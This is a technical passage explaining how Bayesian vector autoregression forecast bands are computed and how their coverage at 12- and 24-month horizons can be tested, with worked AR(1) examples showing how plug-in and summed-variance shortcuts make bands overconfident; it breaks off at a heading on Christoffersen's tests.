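# Calibration of Bayesian VAR forecast bands at 12- and 24-month horizons: coverage tests and overconfidence

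## What a Bayesian forecast band claims

A vector autoregression (VAR) forecasts several economic series at once, typically inflation, output growth and a short-term interest rate, by regressing each on past values of all the series. Christopher Sims introduced VARs to macroeconomics in 1980. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Forecasts from Vector Autoregressions* (Clark and McCracken, 2013) lists many central bank studies that use them, both for single-number forecasts and for fan charts, which show a range of outcomes around a central path. Forecasters now mostly estimate VARs by Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a prior distribution, set before estimation, that describes which parameter values are plausible.

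A Bayesian VAR forecast usually comes with a band, or predictive interval, which should contain the future value with a stated probability, often 90%. Once the outcomes are known, anyone can count how often the bands contained them. If 90% bands contained the outcome only 70% of the time, they understated the risk to anyone who used them to set an interest rate or a budget. Accurate bands matter most one and two years ahead (12 and 24 steps in monthly data), because monetary policy takes roughly that long to affect inflation.

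### The model and its prior

In a VAR with $p$ lags, the values of all $n$ series in month $t$, stacked in the vector $y_t$, follow

$$y_t = c + A_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + A_p y_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim N(0, \Sigma).$$

The vector $c$ holds intercepts, and the matrix $A_j$ holds the effects of values $j$ months back. The shocks $\varepsilon_t$ are the part of the data that past values do not predict, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes their size and how they move together. The symbol $\theta$ denotes all the parameters, $c$, the $A_j$ and $\Sigma$.

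A VAR with three series and twelve lags has 37 coefficients per equation and 111 in all. With twenty series it has 241 per equation, and forty years of monthly data provide only 480 observations to estimate them. Ordinary least squares will fit much of the noise in that sample and carry it into the forecasts.

Bayesian VARs deal with this by shrinkage, which pulls the estimates towards values the forecaster finds plausible in advance. The best-known choice is the Minnesota prior, which Robert Litterman developed in the 1980s. It is centred on a random walk for each series, in which next month's value equals this month's plus noise. The coefficient on a series' own latest value therefore has prior mean one, and every other coefficient has prior mean zero. (For series in growth rates, forecasters often set every prior mean to zero.) The prior pulls coefficients on distant lags more strongly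 towards their prior means than those on recent lags, and coefficients on other variables more strongly than those on a variable's own past.

The arithmetic is simplest with a Normal-Wishart prior, which yields a posterior distribution (the prior updated by the data) of the same form. Let $X$ collect the lagged data, $\hat{B}$ the least-squares coefficients, $B_0$ the prior means and $\Omega_0$ the looseness of the prior. The posterior mean is then

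$$\bar{B} = (\Omega_0^{-1} + X'X)^{-1}(\Omega_0^{-1}B_0 + X'X\hat{B}),$$

a weighted average of prior and data. With a single coefficient, a prior mean of 1 with weight 100 and a least-squares estimate of 0.8 with weight 300 give 0.85. The convenience has a price, as Clark and McCracken explain: this form cannot shrink other variables' lags harder than own lags, so a full Minnesota prior needs slower simulation methods. They also report that shrinkage often improves forecasts, by more as the model grows, though least squares sometimes wins. As the sample grows without limit the term $X'X$ swamps the prior. Macroeconomic samples are a long way from that limit.

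### From posterior to band

A forecaster standing at date $T$, the forecast origin, wants the distribution of $y_{T+h}$, where $h$ is the horizon. If $\theta$ were known, the VAR equation would supply it. Since $\theta$ is uncertain, the Bayesian averages over the posterior:

$$p(y_{T+h} \mid y_{1:T}) = \int p(y_{T+h} \mid y_{1:T}, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid y_{1:T})\, d\theta.$$

This is the posterior predictive distribution. Pajor, Osiewalski and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian ex Post Evaluation of Recursive Multi-Step-Ahead Density Prediction*, use the same integral for unemployment, inflation and interest rates in the United States and Poland. They also integrate over the hidden states that govern the size of shocks in their models.

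The variance of the result has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y_{T+h} \mid y_{1:T}) = E[\mathrm{Var}(y_{T+h} \mid \theta, y_{1:T})] + \mathrm{Var}(E[y_{T+h} \mid \theta, y_{1:T}]).$$

Future shocks produce the first part, and uncertainty about $\theta$ produces the second. A plug-in band leaves out the second part because it treats the estimated parameters as the true ones.

The ends of a 90% band are the 5% and 95% quantiles of the predictive distribution. A computer estimates them by simulating many future paths. If 10,000 simulated values of inflation a year ahead are sorted from lowest to highest, the 500th and 9,500th are the ends of the band. If the distribution were normal with mean 2.5% and standard deviation 1.2 percentage points, the band would run from about 0.5% to 4.5%.

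### Coverage, sharpness and two ways to miss

The 90% stated in advance for the band is its nominal coverage. Empirical coverage is the share of past forecasts that were hits, meaning the outcome fell inside the band. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) calls interval forecasts well calibrated when nominal and empirical coverage agree in the long run, as when 75% intervals for the next day's temperature in Denver contain it on 75% of days.

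A forecast can be calibrated without being informative. Dawid pointed out that a forecaster who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated. Similarly, a band that always spans the middle 90% of past inflation rates may contain the outcome nine times in ten, but it gives no information specific to next year. The second criterion is therefore sharpness, which is how narrow the predictive distribution is, regardless of the outcomes. Rubin (2019), in *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician*, puts calibration first and prefers shorter intervals among those with at least their nominal coverage.

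A forecast band is overconfident if it is too narrow and therefore contains the outcome too rarely. A band can also miss too often because it is centred in the wrong place, so the hit rate alone is not enough to identify the fault. Suppose outcomes are normal with standard deviation 1. A 90% band with the right centre but only 70% of the right width covers 75% of them, with misses split equally above and below. A band of the right width centred 0.95 too low also covers 75%, but nearly all its misses are above. Widening this second band by about 36% would restore 90% coverage but leave the forecast just as biased.

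The distinction between a misplaced centre and a band that is too narrow is less clear when the centre's error varies from one forecast to the next. If those errors average zero, no fixed correction removes them, so a calibrated band has to be wide enough to account for them. If the errors persistently have the same sign, the forecast should be shifted.

### What Bayes's theorem guarantees

There is a sense in which Bayesian bands are always calibrated. The user's guide to the statistical software Stan gives the argument for parameters in Stan's *Bayes is calibrated by construction*, and it carries over directly to forecasts. Draw a parameter value $\theta$ from the prior. Simulate a history from the model with that $\theta$, then let the simulation run $h$ months further. Given the simulated history, the later value has exactly the posterior predictive distribution, because both come from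 the same joint distribution. A band $[L, U]$ computed from that history therefore satisfies

$$P(L \le y_{T+h} \le U \mid y_{1:T}) = 0.9$$

for every history, and so it covers 90% of the time on average over all of them. No large sample is needed and the horizon does not matter. Gelman (2026), in *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations*, calls the result trivial, and it is: the simulation and the analysis use the same assumptions.

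The coverage of a 90% band can be far from 90% for particular parameter values. Suppose inflation equals a long-run mean plus a shock with standard deviation 1, and the prior for the mean is normal around 2 with standard deviation 1. Before any data arrive, the predictive standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$ and the 90% band runs from −0.33 to 4.33. This band covers 98% of outcomes if the true mean is 2, 91% if it is 3, 63% if it is 4 and 25% if it is 5. Averaged over the prior, coverage is exactly 90%. A forecaster working on one country does not know its true mean, and so does not know which coverage rate applies.

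Rubin sets up the general case in the same way, listing possible "Truths", each with its own coverage rate. A classical 95% confidence procedure must reach 95% under every Truth, whereas the Bayesian guarantee applies only to the average coverage, weighted by the prior. Data narrow this gap by moving the posterior towards the economy being forecast. They do so faster when they are more informative about the parameter, and a few decades of persistent series contain little information about long-run means.

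Under some conditions, an average over time in one economy can stand in for an average across economies. Dawid showed that a model's forecasts will in fact be calibrated in the long run if its family of distributions includes the true one, if a long enough record would identify the parameters, and if the prior rules out no parameter value. Macroeconomists cannot defend the first condition, because nobody believes that the economy is a linear system with fixed coefficients and normal shocks of constant variance.

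A wrong model can spoil coverage even with plenty of data. Little (2006), in *Calibrated Bayes*, recalls a study by Hansen, Madow and Tepping in which a survey model passed its diagnostic checks and still produced serious bias. He notes that in a large sample a slight error of this kind can dominate the total error and corrupt the intervals, because the statistical uncertainty shrinks but the bias does not. *Quasi-Bayesian Local Projections* (2025) gives an example closer to macroeconomics. It covers local projections, which estimate the economy's response to a shock with a separate regression for each horizon. In its simulations, the coverage of credible intervals (Bayesian intervals for a parameter) built on a misspecified likelihood departs significantly from the nominal level. Those intervals are for responses rather than forecasts, so the result shows that misspecification can distort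 coverage but not how much it distorts the coverage of VAR bands.

The prior can itself harm calibration. Berger (2006), in *Rejoinder*, warns that uniform priors, the usual attempt at neutrality, calibrate badly in many situations, and that good calibration takes work in each new setting. Wasserman, commenting on an essay by Donald Fraser, says that Bayesian probabilities and frequentist coverage can differ far more in high-dimensional models than in small ones, so the gap could well be large in a VAR with thousands of coefficients.

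### Should a Bayesian care about coverage?

A theorem in Dawid's 1982 paper seems to make checking calibration pointless. It concerns a coherent forecaster, whose probabilities obey the probability calculus, so that no set of bets at those odds loses for certain. Each day the forecaster gives a probability for some event of the next day, knowing how all earlier forecasts turned out. An outsider then picks a subset of days, by any rule that uses only what was known when each forecast was made. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, the share of events that occur on those days converges in the long run to the average forecast probability, because each error, outcome minus probability, has mean zero given the past, and the errors average out to zero.

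The convergence holds with probability one only according to the forecaster's own distribution, which produces the paradox. Even if 80% of outcomes have landed above the forecaster's medians for years, a coherent forecaster must attribute this to chance, because the theory leaves no room for doubt about one's own calibration. Adjusting the next forecast in light of the record would be incoherent. Dawid found this hard to accept and wondered whether some prior might be immune to miscalibration. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) showed that none is. For any forecasting rule, one can construct outcomes that make it miscalibrated. For example, it could rain 80% of the time when the forecast is 30%, and 30% of the time when the forecast is 70%.

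The theorem needs some care at long horizons, because the forecaster does not yet know how recent forecasts turned out. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) concludes that without any such feedback, a coherent forecaster expects calibration on a set of exchangeable events (ones whose order carries no information) only if the forecaster considers them independent. Feedback on a 12-month band comes late, because the previous eleven monthly forecasts are still unresolved when a new one goes out. But the forecasts can be split into twelve interleaved series, each containing every twelfth forecast, so that each forecast is resolved before the next in its series is made. The theorem applies to each series, so the forecaster still expects 90% of outcomes to fall inside the 90% band in the long run. In a short record, hits and misses can cluster even if the model is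 right.

Some Bayesians take all this as a reason to disregard coverage. For Lindley (2000), in *The philosophy of statistics*, uncertainty is personal probability, inference is the calculation of a posterior, and it is unsound even to speak of "the true model". A confidence level describes how an interval behaves given the parameter, but people want the probability of the unknown given the data. In 2007 remarks collected in Giles (2013), *Chris Sims on Bayesianism*, Sims likewise said that people want to characterize uncertainty given the sample they actually observed. Mark Schervish, whose reply to Dawid appears in the forum thread *Difference of calibration and forecast with examples*, doubted that calibration has any role in learning from data. Joseph Kadane, commenting on Dawid's paper, argued that a complete prior already specifies how to respond to every possible record, including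 bad ones, and asked why anyone should change it when one of those records turns up.

An unreasonable interval can also have correct coverage, as Little shows. In his example, seven measurements have mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The textbook 95% interval, 1 ± 0.92, has exactly 95% coverage in repeated samples. But suppose the experimenter knows that the true standard deviation is at least 1.5. The textbook interval ignores this information, and is narrower than the interval for a standard deviation of exactly 1.5, which is 1 ± 1.11. A Bayesian interval that uses the information is 1 ± 1.45.

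So the posterior is the right kind of answer if the model is credible. But coherent beliefs can still be badly wrong. Kadane himself remarks that someone certain of rain on every odd-numbered day and of none on even-numbered days is coherent, and Draper (2006), in *Coherence and calibration*, notes that a coherent Bayesian can use an extremely strong prior that turns out to be wrong. Wasserman (2006), in *Frequentist Bayes is Objective*, includes a short play in which a scientist tells an eminent Bayesian that only 3% of his 95% intervals contained the truth, and the Bayesian replies that he guaranteed coherence but did not guarantee coverage.

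Calibrated Bayes is a compromise that uses Bayesian inference within a model and frequentist checks of the model itself. In *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, Rubin (1984) argued that applied statisticians should reason as Bayesians but keep their probabilities "calibrated to the real world", because comparing Bayesian statements with the frequencies of actual events makes it possible for those statements to be wrong. Little adopts this position because he thinks strict Bayesianism has no built-in protection against a bad model. Rubin's 2019 paper refines the position by arguing that coverage matters most for the Truths that could plausibly have generated the observed data, and much less for those the data contradict. In the inflation example, 25% coverage at a mean of 5 is not a serious concern for a country whose record makes 5 implausible.

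For forecast bands, the argument for calibration is stronger. Much of the dispute concerns parameters, which nobody observes, but next year's inflation rate will be published, so we can check a band against it. Lindley himself accepted scoring rules, which penalise probability forecasts according to what happens, as an empirical check on a person's probabilities. A VAR is also not anyone's complete system of beliefs. Dawid saw no dilemma for a constructed statistical system, because its users adopt it tentatively and modify or discard it once its predictions conflict with reality. An economist who widens a VAR's bands after a run of misses is making that kind of modification and sacrifices no one's coherent beliefs. Dawid warned, however, that the repaired forecasts are not guaranteed to be better calibrated than the coherent ones they replace.

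## How a VAR's 12- and 24-month bands are computed

Forecasters usually compute a VAR's bands by simulation, because no formula gives the posterior predictive distribution more than one month ahead. Some use quicker methods, which can leave out a large part of the variance at 12 and 24 months.

### The simulation

Karlsson (2012), in *Forecasting with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*, gives the algorithm for a VAR with a Normal-Wishart posterior. For a monthly model and a 24-month horizon, the steps are as follows.

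1. Draw a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from its posterior, which is an inverse Wishart distribution (a standard distribution for covariance matrices).
2. Draw the intercepts and lag coefficients from their posterior given that $\Sigma$, which is normal.
3. Draw 24 monthly shock vectors from $N(0, \Sigma)$, using the same $\Sigma$.
4. Compute month $T+1$ from the VAR equation with the observed data, the drawn coefficients and the first shock. Compute month $T+2$ in the same way, treating the simulated month $T+1$ as if it were data, and continue to month $T+24$.
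5. Store the path and go back to step 1, until there are, say, 10,000 paths.
6. For each series, take the 5% and 95% quantiles of the simulated values for month 24 as the ends of the 90% band. Do the same for month 12.

Discarding the drawn parameters and keeping only the paths averages over $\theta$ in the predictive integral. The same set of paths can be used for every horizon and for any quantity that depends on several months. If the VAR describes monthly changes in inflation, for example, the forecaster adds the changes along each path to the last observed level to get the level of inflation in month 24, then sorts the levels.

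The ends of the band have some simulation noise. Karlsson gives the large-sample standard error of a simulated quantile as $\sqrt{q(1-q)/R}\,/f$, where $q$ is the quantile's probability, $R$ the number of paths and $f$ the predictive density at that point. For a normal forecast distribution with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, each end of a 90% band has a standard error of about 0.025 points with 10,000 paths and 0.08 points with 1,000. The band is about 4 points wide, so this noise hardly affects coverage.

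These figures assume independent draws, which take little computation under the Normal-Wishart form. Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2012), in *Bayesian VARs*, use 18 monthly US series and 13 lags, which makes 235 coefficients per equation and 4,230 in all. A general method of drawing the coefficients must factorise a 4,230 by 4,230 matrix, which takes about 76 billion operations. The Normal-Wishart form replaces this matrix with a 235 by 235 matrix and an 18 by 18 matrix, which together take about 13 million operations to factorise.

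A full Minnesota prior does not have this structure, so the forecaster has to use Gibbs sampling, which draws the coefficients and the covariance matrix in turn, each given the latest value of the other. Successive draws are correlated, so 10,000 of them contain less information than 10,000 independent draws. The forecaster also has to discard the early draws because they still depend on the starting point. Karlsson warns that careless use of such methods can give completely misleading results.

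### Why there is no formula beyond one month

The one-month-ahead forecast is linear in the coefficients because they multiply only observed data. With a Normal-Wishart posterior, the predictive distribution is therefore a Student t, which is bell-shaped with slightly fatter tails than the normal.

Two months ahead the forecast is no longer linear. For a VAR with two lags,

$$y_{T+2} = c + A_1 c + (A_1^2 + A_2)\, y_T + A_1 A_2\, y_{T-1} + A_1 \varepsilon_{T+1} + \varepsilon_{T+2}.$$

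The coefficients now multiply each other and the shock in month $T+1$. If $A_1$ is normally distributed, neither $A_1^2$ nor $A_1\varepsilon_{T+1}$ is. At 24 months the expression contains $A_1^{24}$.

For any fixed parameter values $\theta$, $y_{T+24}$ is exactly normal, so the only difficulty is averaging over $\theta$. The predictive distribution is a mixture of normal distributions with different centres and widths, one for each possible $\theta$. For autoregressions with outside explanatory variables, Liu (1995), in *Bayesian Multiperiod Forecasts for ARX Models*, derived a mixture of Student t densities that approximates this distribution without simulation. Simulation requires no such derivation and works for any model whose parameters a computer can draw.

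### Iterated and direct forecasts

The algorithm above produces an iterated forecast by estimating a one-month model and running it forward 24 times. A direct forecast uses a separate regression for each horizon. For example, the 24-month regression for inflation uses the values of all the series from at least 24 months earlier. A direct forecast is linear in its coefficients at every horizon, so the Student t formula applies and no simulation is needed.

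The formula treats the regression's errors as independent, but at long horizons they are not. The error of a 24-month forecast combines the shocks of 24 months, so forecasts made in consecutive months share 23 of them. A regression on 480 months of data has 456 pairs of starting points and outcomes, but only 20 two-year periods that do not overlap. Treating the pairs as independent makes the coefficient estimates look much more precise than they are. Carriero and colleagues acknowledge this problem but use the formula, as earlier studies did.

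Direct forecasts have an advantage when the one-month model is misspecified, because iterating it generally compounds its errors as the horizon grows. A 24-month regression fits the 24-month relationship directly, and its residuals measure how large 24-month errors have been in the sample. If the one-month model is right, iterating it uses the data more efficiently.

Carriero and colleagues compared the two methods on US forecasts from 1986 to 2010, at horizons of up to 12 months. Below six months the differences were under 1%. At longer horizons the direct forecasts had root mean squared errors about 2.3% larger on average. Their average log score, the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, was lower by about 0.064, which means they gave the outcomes about 6% less density. The log score rewards both calibration and sharpness, so the result does not show which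 method has better coverage. The comparison also does not include the 24-month horizon.

### Future shocks, coefficients and the covariance matrix

Step 4 can be written as a formula. If $m_h(A)$ is the forecast that coefficients $A$ give when all future shocks are zero, then

$$y_{T+h} = m_h(A) + \sum_{j=0}^{h-1} \Psi_j\, \varepsilon_{T+h-j},$$

where $\Psi_j$ is the matrix of effects that a shock has $j$ months later. It follows from the coefficients by the recursion $\Psi_0 = I$ and $\Psi_j = A_1\Psi_{j-1} + \dots + A_p\Psi_{j-p}$, with $\Psi_j = 0$ for negative $j$. The two-part split of the predictive variance then becomes

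$$\mathrm{Var}(y_{T+h} \mid y_{1:T}) = E\Big[\sum_{j=0}^{h-1} \Psi_j \Sigma \Psi_j'\Big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(m_h(A)\big),$$

with both the expectation and the variance taken over the posterior.

Uncertainty about the coefficients also affects the first part, because $\Psi_j$ depends on them. When it is uncertain how quickly a shock dies out, the variance averaged over the possible coefficients is usually larger than the variance computed at the average coefficients.

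If the posterior for $\Sigma$ were independent of the posterior for the coefficients, uncertainty about $\Sigma$ would fatten the tails of the predictive distribution without changing its variance, which would depend on $\Sigma$ only through its posterior mean. The effect is small in samples of ordinary length. With 120 months of data, 37 coefficients per equation and a flat prior, the one-month predictive distribution is a Student t with 83 degrees of freedom, and its 90% band extends 1.66 standard deviations each way, compared with 1.645 for a normal distribution.

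A poor estimate of $\Sigma$ distorts the bands more than ignoring the uncertainty around a good one. Suppose a forecaster fits 241 coefficients per equation to 480 months by least squares and estimates the shock variance as the average squared residual. Because the regression fits much of the noise, the estimate is on average 239/480 of the true variance, or about half. A nominal 90% band would then cover about 75% even if the coefficients were exactly right. Dividing the sum of squared residuals by 239 instead of 480 removes this bias, and shrinkage reduces the overfitting that causes it.

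Correlations between the shocks also affect the bands, because a shock to one series spreads to the others over the following months. Litterman's original method fixed $\Sigma$ and set all its correlations to zero. When Carriero and colleagues put a fixed matrix without correlations into their model and changed nothing else, the average log score fell by about 0.25. Litterman's method also shrank the coefficients on other variables' lags more strongly, and when they added that too, the score fell by only 0.014.

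### The plug-in band: a worked example

A plug-in band comes from the same algorithm without steps 1 and 2. Every path uses the posterior means of the parameters, so only the shocks differ across paths.

A model with one series and one lag, an AR(1), is enough to show what this leaves out:

$$y_t - \mu = \phi\,(y_{t-1} - \mu) + \varepsilon_t.$$

Suppose the shock variance is 1, there are 120 months of data, and the posterior means are $\phi = 0.95$ for the slope and $\mu = 0$ for the long-run mean. The series then has a long-run variance of $1/(1-0.95^2) = 10.26$ and a standard deviation of 3.20. Suppose also that the forecast origin is two standard deviations above the mean, so that $y_T = 6.41$. The 24-month outcome is

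$$y_{T+24} = \mu + \phi^{24}(y_T - \mu) + \sum_{j=0}^{23}\phi^j \varepsilon_{T+24-j}.$$

**Future shocks.** Their variance is $\sum_{j=0}^{23} 0.95^{2j} = (1 - 0.95^{48})/(1 - 0.95^2) = 0.915/0.0975 = 9.38$.

In large samples the variance of the slope is about $(1-\phi^2)/T = 0.0975/120 = 0.00081$, so its standard deviation is about 0.0285. A small change in the slope moves the 24-month forecast by $24 \times 0.95^{23} \times 6.41 = 47.2$ times as much. Uncertainty about the slope therefore adds $47.2^2 \times 0.00081 = 1.81$ to the forecast variance.

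The variance of the estimated mean is about $1/[(1-\phi)^2 T] = 1/(0.0025 \times 120) = 3.33$. By month 24, the forecast has moved a fraction $1 - 0.95^{24} = 0.708$ of the way back to the mean, so error in the estimated mean adds $0.708^2 \times 3.33 = 1.67$ to the forecast variance.

The total variance is 12.87, so the standard deviation is 3.59. The plug-in band uses only 9.38 of that variance, which gives a standard deviation of 3.06, so it extends 5.04 on each side of the forecast instead of 5.90. Its ends are $1.645 \times 3.06/3.59 = 1.40$ true standard deviations from the centre, and a normal distribution has about 84% of its probability within that range.

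The same calculation at other horizons gives:

| Horizon | Future shocks | Slope | Mean | Total variance | Coverage of a 90% plug-in band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.04 | 89% |
| 12 months | 7.26 | 1.55 | 0.70 | 9.52 | 85% |
| 24 months | 9.38 | 1.81 | 1.67 | 12.87 | 84% |

Parameter uncertainty makes up 4% of the forecast variance one month ahead and 27% at 24 months, so a forecaster who checked only one-month bands would find almost nothing wrong. The loss of coverage also depends on the forecast origin. If the forecast starts with the series at its mean, an error in the slope has no first-order effect, and the 24-month plug-in band covers about 87%. If the origin is again two standard deviations from the mean but the model is estimated on 480 months of data instead of 120, the band covers about 88%.

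The first-order approximations somewhat understate the forecast variance because they evaluate the shock variance at a slope of 0.95, and a slope of 0.98 raises that variance by much more than a slope of 0.92 lowers it. If the posterior for the slope is normal, the shock variance averages 11.1, and the slope's effect on the centre of the forecast adds 3.6 instead of 1.8. Integrating over the slope numerically, with the variance of the mean held at 3.33, gives a coverage of about 82% for the plug-in band.

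The shortcut does much less harm to point forecasts, which may explain why it has lasted. According to Karlsson, Litterman used it for his published forecasts in the 1980s because computers were slow. In an earlier version of their paper, Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2011) compared it with full simulation and found that relative root mean squared errors differed only in the third digit. In the AR(1), averaging $\phi^{24}$ over the posterior gives a forecast of 2.39 and using the average slope gives 1.87, but this gap raises the root mean squared error by only about 1% because the outcome itself varies so much more. In the 2012 version, Carriero and colleagues recommend the shortcut for point forecasts but say that the harm to density forecasts is unlikely to be small.

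### What discarding explosive draws does

In the AR(1) example, about 4% of the posterior for the slope lies above 1. A slope above 1 makes the process explosive, meaning that shocks grow over time instead of dying out. A VAR is explosive when its coefficient matrix, after the model is rewritten as a one-lag system, has an eigenvalue greater than 1 in absolute value. Many forecasters discard explosive draws and draw again.

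Discarding the explosive draws makes the bands narrower. At a slope of 1.02 the shocks have a 24-month variance of 39, four times the value at 0.95, so a few explosive draws add a lot to the predictive variance. If we take the mean as known in the example, the predictive variance is 14.7 with all the draws and 11.9 without the explosive ones. Discarding 4% of the draws removes about a fifth of the variance and about a tenth of the standard deviation. The 90% band narrows by less than a tenth, because it already excludes most of the extreme outcomes. Its centre also moves slightly towards the mean.

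Discarding explosive draws is equivalent to using a prior that gives explosive behaviour zero probability. Heaps, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) note a practical advantage of stationary processes in *Bayesian inference of sparsity in stable vector autoregressive processes*, which is that their forecast variances do not grow without bound as the horizon lengthens. If the economist is sure that inflation cannot explode, the narrower band is correct. But over two years a slope slightly above 1 is hard to tell from one slightly below, and the explosive draws may represent long drifts like those inflation and interest rates have shown. In that case, removing them makes the band too narrow.

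The share of explosive draws depends on the size of the model and the length of the sample. As a VAR gains series or lags, each coefficient becomes less certain and more of the posterior lies in the explosive region, as Heaps and colleagues explain. *Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs* (2025) estimated VARs by least squares on random sets of seven US series with 144 quarterly observations. Only 0.4% of the samples gave an explosive estimate, nearly all of them with six lags, where each equation has 42 coefficients. But the estimates were persistent, and a posterior centred just inside the boundary can still have many draws beyond it. The Minnesota prior adds to the share of explosive draws when the data are in levels. In an AR(1) with a prior mean of 1, half the prior probability lies on explosive slopes.

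Another problem with discarding explosive draws is that it gives the right posterior only if the prior's settings, such as its overall tightness, are fixed in advance. If the forecaster estimates them too, cutting off the explosive region changes the prior's normalising constant, which then depends on those settings and has no convenient formula. *Enforcing stationarity through the prior in vector autoregressions* (2020) avoids this by putting the prior directly on the stationary region, so every draw is usable. The paper applies this method to VARs with 3, 10 and 20 series and four lags.

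### Adding up one-month variances

*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) uses a different shortcut, described in Appendix D. Simulating every forecast would be slow because the paper re-estimates VARs of about twenty series every month, for three economies and three priors. The models describe changes in year-on-year inflation, so the paper forecasts the level 12 months ahead by iterating the model at the posterior mean and adding the 12 predicted changes to the latest inflation rate. It sums the 12 one-month variances to get the forecast's variance, then uses a normal band.

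This band includes some coefficient uncertainty, unlike a plug-in band, because each one-month variance contains a term for it. But summing these variances is correct only if the errors in successive changes are independent, which is the stated assumption. When changes are autocorrelated, a shock that raises this month's change also raises or lowers the next few, so the errors accumulate or cancel.

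Take changes with autocorrelation 0.3 and shock variance 1, and suppose the parameters are known. The error in the first month's change is $\varepsilon_1$, and the error in the second is $\varepsilon_2 + 0.3\varepsilon_1$. After two months the level is off by $1.3\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$, which has variance 2.69, while the sum of the one-month variances is 2. After 12 months the earliest shock has had almost its full effect of $1/(1-0.3) = 1.43$, and the variance of the level is

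$$\sum_{m=1}^{12}\left(\frac{1-0.3^m}{1-0.3}\right)^2 = 22.9,$$

against a sum of 12. The band has 72% of the right width, so a nominal 90% band covers about 77%. At 24 months it covers about 76%. Using the variance of each month's own forecast error, which rises from 1 to about 1.1, gives a sum of 13.1 and coverage of only 79%, because the correlations between months are still missing.

With an autocorrelation of −0.3, the band is too wide instead, because part of each shock is undone the following month. The true 12-month variance is 7.4, so the band covers about 96% of outcomes.

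For year-on-year inflation, summing one-month error variances can make the 24-month band too wide. If monthly inflation were pure noise around a constant, changes in the year-on-year rate would be uncorrelated except at a lag of 12 months, where the autocorrelation would be −0.5, because each monthly figure enters the annual rate once and drops out a year later. A model with one lag of these changes would forecast no change. Its error variance would be 24 times the variance of monthly inflation at both 12 and 24 months, since in each case the error is the difference between the inflation rates of two non-overlapping years. Summing the one-month error variances would give the correct 24 times at 12 months but 48 times at 24 months, where the 90% band would cover 98% of outcomes.

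The summed variance also understates the coefficient uncertainty that it includes. An error in a coefficient affects every month of the forecast in the same way, so its effects add up in full instead of partly cancelling. Suppose monthly changes are independent with variance 1, and the forecaster estimates their mean from 120 months. The estimated mean has variance 1/120. Adding this separately for each of 12 months contributes 0.1, but the error in the level is 12 times the error in the mean, which contributes $144/120 = 1.2$. This contribution grows with the square of the horizon, so at 24 months it is 4.8, while the summed method adds only 0.2. This understatement alone reduces the coverage of 90% bands to about 88% at 12 months and 87% at 24.

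These illustrations do not measure the error in Grob and colleagues' bands, which depends on the autocorrelations in their fitted models. They found that their Bayesian VARs were overconfident, but we cannot tell from this arithmetic how much of that came from the shortcut. There is some evidence that the changes they forecast are not independent. They used a statistical criterion to choose among single-series models of inflation, and for Switzerland (81% of cases) and the euro area (48%) they most often selected a model with a single lag of the change. For the United States, they more often selected a model in which each change depends on the previous two shocks.

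A forecaster can correctly compute the contribution of future shocks without simulation. For a VAR in changes, the variance of the level after $h$ months at fixed parameters is $\sum_{m=1}^{h} C_m \Sigma C_m'$, where $C_m = \Psi_0 + \dots + \Psi_{m-1}$ is the total effect of a shock on the level $m-1$ months later. This takes a few more matrix multiplications than adding up one-month variances. The result is still a plug-in band, which omits coefficient uncertainty. Including that uncertainty properly requires drawing the coefficients once for each path and keeping them fixed along it.

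## Testing coverage when forecasts overlap

A forecaster can check whether a VAR's 90% bands contain the outcome 90% of the time by working out the bands the model would have produced at each past date and counting how many contained the outcome. It is harder to decide whether a low count reflects a bad model or bad luck, especially at 12 and 24 months, because forecasts made a month apart cover nearly the same period.

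### Replaying the past

Suppose the data are monthly and run from January 1980 to December 2023. An out-of-sample exercise has these steps.

1. Choose the forecast origins. The first has to leave enough earlier data to estimate the model, and the last has to leave 24 months for the outcome to arrive. Origins from January 2002 to December 2021 meet both conditions, and there are 240 of them.
2. At the first origin, estimate the model using only data up to that month.
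3. Simulate the predictive distribution and store the ends of the 90% band for months 12 and 24.
4. Move the origin forward a month, estimate the model again, and continue to the last origin.
5. Score each hit 1 and each miss 0.

The restriction in step 2 applies to the prior as well as the coefficients. If the forecaster sets the prior's tightness to the value that forecast best over the whole period, outcomes from 2020 influence the bands for 2005, and the exercise makes the model look better than it is.

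Estimation can use an expanding window, which always starts in 1980, or a rolling window, which keeps only the most recent 20 years, say. An expanding window uses more data, but the method under test changes as the sample grows from 265 months at the first origin to 504 at the last. In the AR(1) example, the coverage of a 24-month plug-in band rose from 84% to 88% when the sample grew from 120 months to 480, so a single hit rate can be an average of quite different coverage rates. A rolling window keeps the amount of estimation error roughly constant and drops old data that may no longer describe the economy, but it leaves more uncertainty about the parameters.

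The choice between rolling and expanding windows also affects which tests have a theoretical basis. Clark and McCracken consider tests of whether two models forecast equally well with estimated coefficients. Ordinary t-tests of this are valid with rolling windows, but when Clark and McCracken wrote, no theory supported them for VARs with expanding windows, although the tests behaved reasonably in their simulations. Coverage tests raise a similar problem, because users want to know whether a band is right as issued, estimation error included. Tsyplakov (2015), in *Theoretical Guidelines for a Partially Informed Forecast Examiner*, argues that an examiner should treat a forecasting method as a black box and judge only its output. The forecaster should build any parameter uncertainty into the forecast before the test. Estimation error therefore does not excuse a plug-in band that fails the test.

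Data revisions also complicate coverage tests. Statistical agencies revise GDP for years after its first release, so a model estimated on today's figures uses information that nobody had at the forecast origin. A real-time exercise uses the data as published at each origin, and it must also specify which release counts as the outcome. Suppose errors in forecasting growth have a standard deviation of 1.2 points against the first release, and revisions later add an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The standard deviation against the final figures is then 1.3 points, and a band that covers 90% of first releases covers only 87% of final figures. Clark and McCracken add that revisions change the variance of many test statistics. Forecasts of consumer price inflation are easier to evaluate because agencies revise it much less.

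### Christoffersen's tests

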